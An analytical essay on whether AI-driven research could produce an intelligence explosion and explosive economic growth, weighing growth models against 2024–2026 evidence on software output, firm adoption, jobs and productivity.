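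A test by METR gives some evidence that doesn't come from the AI companies. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR asked six AI models to improve a version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The test was hard because earlier contestants had already made the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit.

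Companies also learn from one another, so a loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration inside any one company could still sustain one across the industry. Burtsev shows how this could happen. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its only rival, and the same is true in reverse. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they get 1.1 new improvements from each old one.

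Chan, Hinton and colleagues focus mainly on what would happen if AI did all the research. They argue that copying AI researchers could add the equivalent of millions of people to the mere thousands who work on the most advanced AI, and they think this could compress years of progress into months or less. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they also accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The hardware limit could matter a great deal, because millions of extra researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

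Their warning is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which covers the feedback up to mid-2026. Two members of Cunningham's group wrote in the METR note that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8 per cent.

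### From AI research to the whole economy

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other work. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress may be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. AI could become very good at these while improving slowly at running a hospital.

People who expect the whole economy to grow explosively think that AI and robots will eventually replace most human labour. For most of history, a larger economy fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which made the economy larger. The economist Michael Kremer found that growth over the past million years was roughly proportional to the size of the population. This loop weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic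 Growth?* (2021) that AI could restore it, because people can build new AI workers as soon as they can pay for them.

Suppose 100 robots can do all the work in an economy and also build 30 more robots each year. The economy grows by 30 per cent a year even if the robots never improve, and faster if they also do research that improves them. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found explosive growth plausible, but thought nobody had grounds for high confidence in it.

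In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. That can't happen in a real economy, and Ord notes that researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before that point. But output could still grow enormously before then.

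Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why growth might stay modest. When machines make something very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further progress adds less to the economy. Farming, for example, became much more productive and now makes up only about 1 per cent of American output. Growth then depends on essential work that is hard to improve.

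Benjamin Jones's model of research combines productivity across tasks using a harmonic mean. If the same holds for the whole economy and people still have to do a tenth of the work, even infinitely productive machines can make the economy at most ten times as large. The economy could still approach that size quickly. Growing tenfold in ten years would take about 26 per cent a year.

Growth after that depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human work. If the human share halves every two years, the limit doubles every two years, which allows growth of about 41 per cent a year. If the share falls only from 10 to 9 per cent over a decade, the limit rises by about 11 per cent in that time.

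In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the history of automation in America to model its future. They find that growth would speed up only gradually, over decades, because the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The historical record supports Jones and Tonetti, but it comes from machines that could each do only a few tasks. An AI that could learn almost any job might take over the remaining tasks much faster.

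People may also keep control of some steps that machines could perform. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and self-improvement may not be able to continue without such data centres.

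## What has changed since 2024 as AI systems improved

AI systems improved very quickly between 2024 and late 2026, so those years are a partial test of whether greater capability soon changes the world. The systems scored much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, matched the best human forecasters, and began to solve famous problems in mathematics.

The test is only partial because two years is a short time and people disagree about whether these systems are intelligent enough to count. Someone who thinks intelligence is decisive can say that the large effects will start at a higher level of intelligence, but that claim is hard to check unless they specify the level.

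Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that AGI "is certainly here" and yet "the world remains much the same". People still drive to work, sit in front of computers, scroll on their phones and collect their pay. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged". She recalls someone at a conference saying that if he had seen today's AI a few years ago, he would have expected much higher economic growth by now.

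These are impressions, and a technology can change a lot of work before it visibly changes our surroundings. To see how far AI's effects have spread, we can start with the people who use it most and work outward.

### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to look for early effects because programmers adopted AI sooner than most people, do nearly all their work on computers, and leave a record of every change they make.

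*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which work on an assignment alone.

Many developers use AI without leaving any trace in the data, so a developer who seems not to use AI may be a poor comparison. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. People might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, so the researchers checked for this by running the same test on coding tools that don't use AI.

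The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with what they would otherwise have produced.

| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

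AI's effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing a finished version. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

A simple example shows how severe that is. Suppose AI does one stage, people do the next, and the two matter equally. If AI's stage produces *a* times as much as before and people do the same amount of work, then with this elasticity total output is

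(½ × *a*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times what it was. Doubling AI's stage raises output by 21 per cent, and improving it without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. In Jones's model of research the limit would be a doubling, so software seems to have tighter bottlenecks than he assumed for science.

More releases don't necessarily mean people use more software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But people's use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never gets even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found the good ones yet, and we can't tell which from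 the data.

Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding about books. New releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell.

#### One company's attempt to double its output

App stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

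It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is reasonable, but developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

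The target doesn't seem to have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows that the extra code was useful, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Much of the extra work fell to code reviewers. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. As the company handed much of the checking to AI, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, though some defects take a long time to show.

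Both papers report that agents have made programmers produce a good deal more, though they measure the amount of output rather than its value. By contrast, in an earlier trial from 2025, which both papers cite, AI made experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

### Firms that use AI and firms that profit from it

Most firms don't sell software, so AI has to help them in other ways. Estimates of how many firms use AI vary greatly, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

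| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90 per cent |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | American individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41 per cent |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | American firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 32 per cent |
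| Census Bureau, same period | American firms that use AI, each counted once | 18 per cent |

Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives the second figure, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives the two Census figures. The Census figure is low partly because most firms are very small, and a café with four staff counts as much as a bank. Some employees may also use a chatbot at work without their employer counting it as the firm's use of AI.

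AI adoption is rising gradually. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it six months later. If the share rose by three percentage points every six months, it would take five years to go from 20 per cent to half of all firms. This is only an illustration, because new technologies often spread faster once they are common.

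These figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI only to write job advertisements might answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Part of the rise since then may come from the new wording.

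McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 1,719 people. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

Although 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant, which was also unchanged.

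McKinsey sells advice on using AI, and a large share of the respondents were top executives, so the survey doesn't represent the economy as a whole. People also judge their own productivity poorly. He and colleagues mention that developers liked early autocomplete tools even where researchers could measure little or no benefit. But the flat profit figure is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, since McKinsey had good reason to prefer a rise.

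### Jobs

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, layoffs should have risen, but first-time claims for unemployment benefit in America were at a 57-year low in November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Smith also sees no significant disruption to employment, though he notes that people are staying in their jobs longer.

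Managers have expected more job losses from AI than have happened. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction. The share expecting one in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39 per cent.

AI could be harming workers even when layoffs are low, because a firm that uses AI in place of trainees can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. This is hard to detect in national totals, since people looking for their first job in a few occupations are a tiny part of the workforce. Researchers have to compare young people in the jobs that AI does best with young people in other jobs, and even then a difference could come from something else that affected those industries, such as higher interest rates.

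Workers may also lose out while keeping their jobs. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of American output fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent over the previous year, while hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. We would expect this if AI were moving income from workers to the owners of machines, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

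### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow by that much in a year if it kept up the same pace. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government revised its estimate up from 3.4 per cent, partly because of stronger investment in AI and software.

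Building a data centre adds to economic output during construction, even if nobody ever uses it. Using AI raises output only if it helps people do more or better work. The claim that AI will reshape the world is mostly about use, but so far the effect of construction is much easier to find in the statistics.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4 per cent annual rate in the quarter, and spending on software at 9.6 per cent. A later estimate in the Khaleej Times put growth in all business equipment spending at 21.8 per cent, the fastest since 2020.

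These figures overstate AI's contribution because America imports many of the chips. If a company buys $100 million of foreign chips, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract the same amount for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. In the third quarter, imports of all kinds subtracted 2.58 percentage points from growth.

Data centres may also take builders and materials away from other projects. Home building fell at a 3.3 per cent annual rate, which Rainey attributes to investment in data centres. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Housing investment had by then fallen in six of the last seven quarters, and both causes could have contributed.

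Gains from using AI should appear in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Most of the figures below come from the Tribune's report, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

| Period | Growth in American labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 per cent a year |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2 per cent a year |
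| 2024 | 3.2 per cent |
| 2025 | 2.3 per cent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 per cent |

Productivity growth is faster than it was in the 2010s, but it peaked in 2024, before agents became common, and has slowed since then while AI has improved. AI probably did not cause most of the 2024 surge, because at the start of 2025 only about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using it within six months.

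AI could still have had a real effect, because even a large improvement in one part of the economy can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary fluctuations that other causes produce in the total. Suppose AI made 5 per cent of all work 40 per cent more productive. The same output would then take about 1.4 per cent fewer hours. Spread over two years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is the whole difference between growth in the 2010s and growth since.

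The figures rule out a very large effect so far. At 2.1 per cent a year, output per hour takes about 33 years to double. Jones's tenfold threshold, applied to the productivity of the whole economy, would mean growth of around 15 per cent a year.

#### What has moved fast

Spending on AI has grown much faster than its measured benefits. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The company was then spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request. The tool could still be worth the money, since $856 a month is small compared with a developer's salary. But anyone judging AI's usefulness by its sales growth would have greatly overestimated what the company got from it.

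About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their organisations' use of it, although most planned to invest more.

Investors have begun to ask the same question. Technology companies borrowed heavily for AI over the past year, and by late November 2026 American share prices were on course for their worst November since 2008. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, told reporters that investment might cool later in 2027. He didn't expect this to be a disaster for growth, because America would import fewer chips.

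### Four readings of the gap

AI's performance on tests has therefore improved much more than its effect on the economy has grown. People have offered four main explanations for this gap, and each implies something different about the next few years.

| Explanation | Why the effects are small so far | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People haven't yet reorganised their work around AI | Firms that already use AI keep gaining, even if the models stop improving |
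| Bottlenecks | Steps that AI doesn't do limit the whole process | Output jumps when something speeds up the slowest step |
| A ceiling on useful intelligence | Being smarter adds little to most tasks | Each new model helps less than the last, even where AI does the whole job |
| Mismeasurement | The statistics miss the benefits | Direct measures of what people get improve while official growth hardly changes |

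One more year of ordinary growth would fit all four, so the best evidence will come from following particular firms and tasks.

#### Delay

He and colleagues provide some support for delay. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months. The gains were also much larger in newer code (44 per cent) than in code from before 2022 (12 per cent, which could be due to chance). This resembles electrification, when new factories gained more than old ones. But the newer code also used more modern technology. The models also improved during those nine months, so developers may have gained from better AI rather than from practice. The researchers tried to separate these two effects but couldn't.

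McKinsey's survey also gives some support to the idea that the gains are delayed, because the few organisations with large gains were more likely to have redesigned how they work. But many more large firms used agents widely in the past year, and the share that credited AI with any profit stayed flat. If that share is still flat after two or three more years of growing use, delay will be a poor explanation.

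#### Bottlenecks

Teslo blames the slow economic effects on bottlenecks, including governance and other friction. The clearest evidence for this is that the gains shrink between code and releases, at each stage where people still do the work.

Bottlenecks can also shift quickly. When pull requests piled up, the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months. But software reviewers have no legal monopoly on approving code, and a hospital or planning board couldn't hand over its decisions so easily. If bottlenecks are the main explanation, we should expect sudden gains in industries that are free to automate the next step and very little gain in others.

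#### A ceiling on useful intelligence

Sosin, the investor who argues that better reasoning doesn't produce new facts, thinks superintelligence has already arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental". As a test, he suggests talking to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which was smarter, but an hour's conversation is weak evidence of what a system can do.

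In coding, at least, the gains from AI show no sign of levelling off yet. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent, and the total gain rose to 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But the later tools also did more of the work, so they may have helped for reasons other than greater intelligence. A better test would give people the same tool with either a weaker or a stronger model and compare what they finish. If stronger models stopped helping even on jobs that AI did from start to finish, bottlenecks in human work couldn't be the reason.

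#### Mismeasurement

Some benefits of AI do not appear in economic statistics. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI. If a firm used to pay $50,000 for a program and an employee now makes an equally good one in two days, the firm is better off, but recorded spending on software falls. National figures are also rough. One month's revision to third-quarter growth was 0.9 percentage points, larger than the effect in the example of AI improving 5 per cent of all work.

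Other evidence counts against mismeasurement as the main explanation. Downloads and ratings, which don't depend on prices, show no increase in the use of new apps. Firms can also see their own profits without relying on government statistics.

But AI can produce real benefits even when profits stay flat. If every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, competition may force them all to charge less, which would pass the gains to their clients. To measure those gains, researchers would have to look at the price and quality of contracts rather than law firms' earnings.
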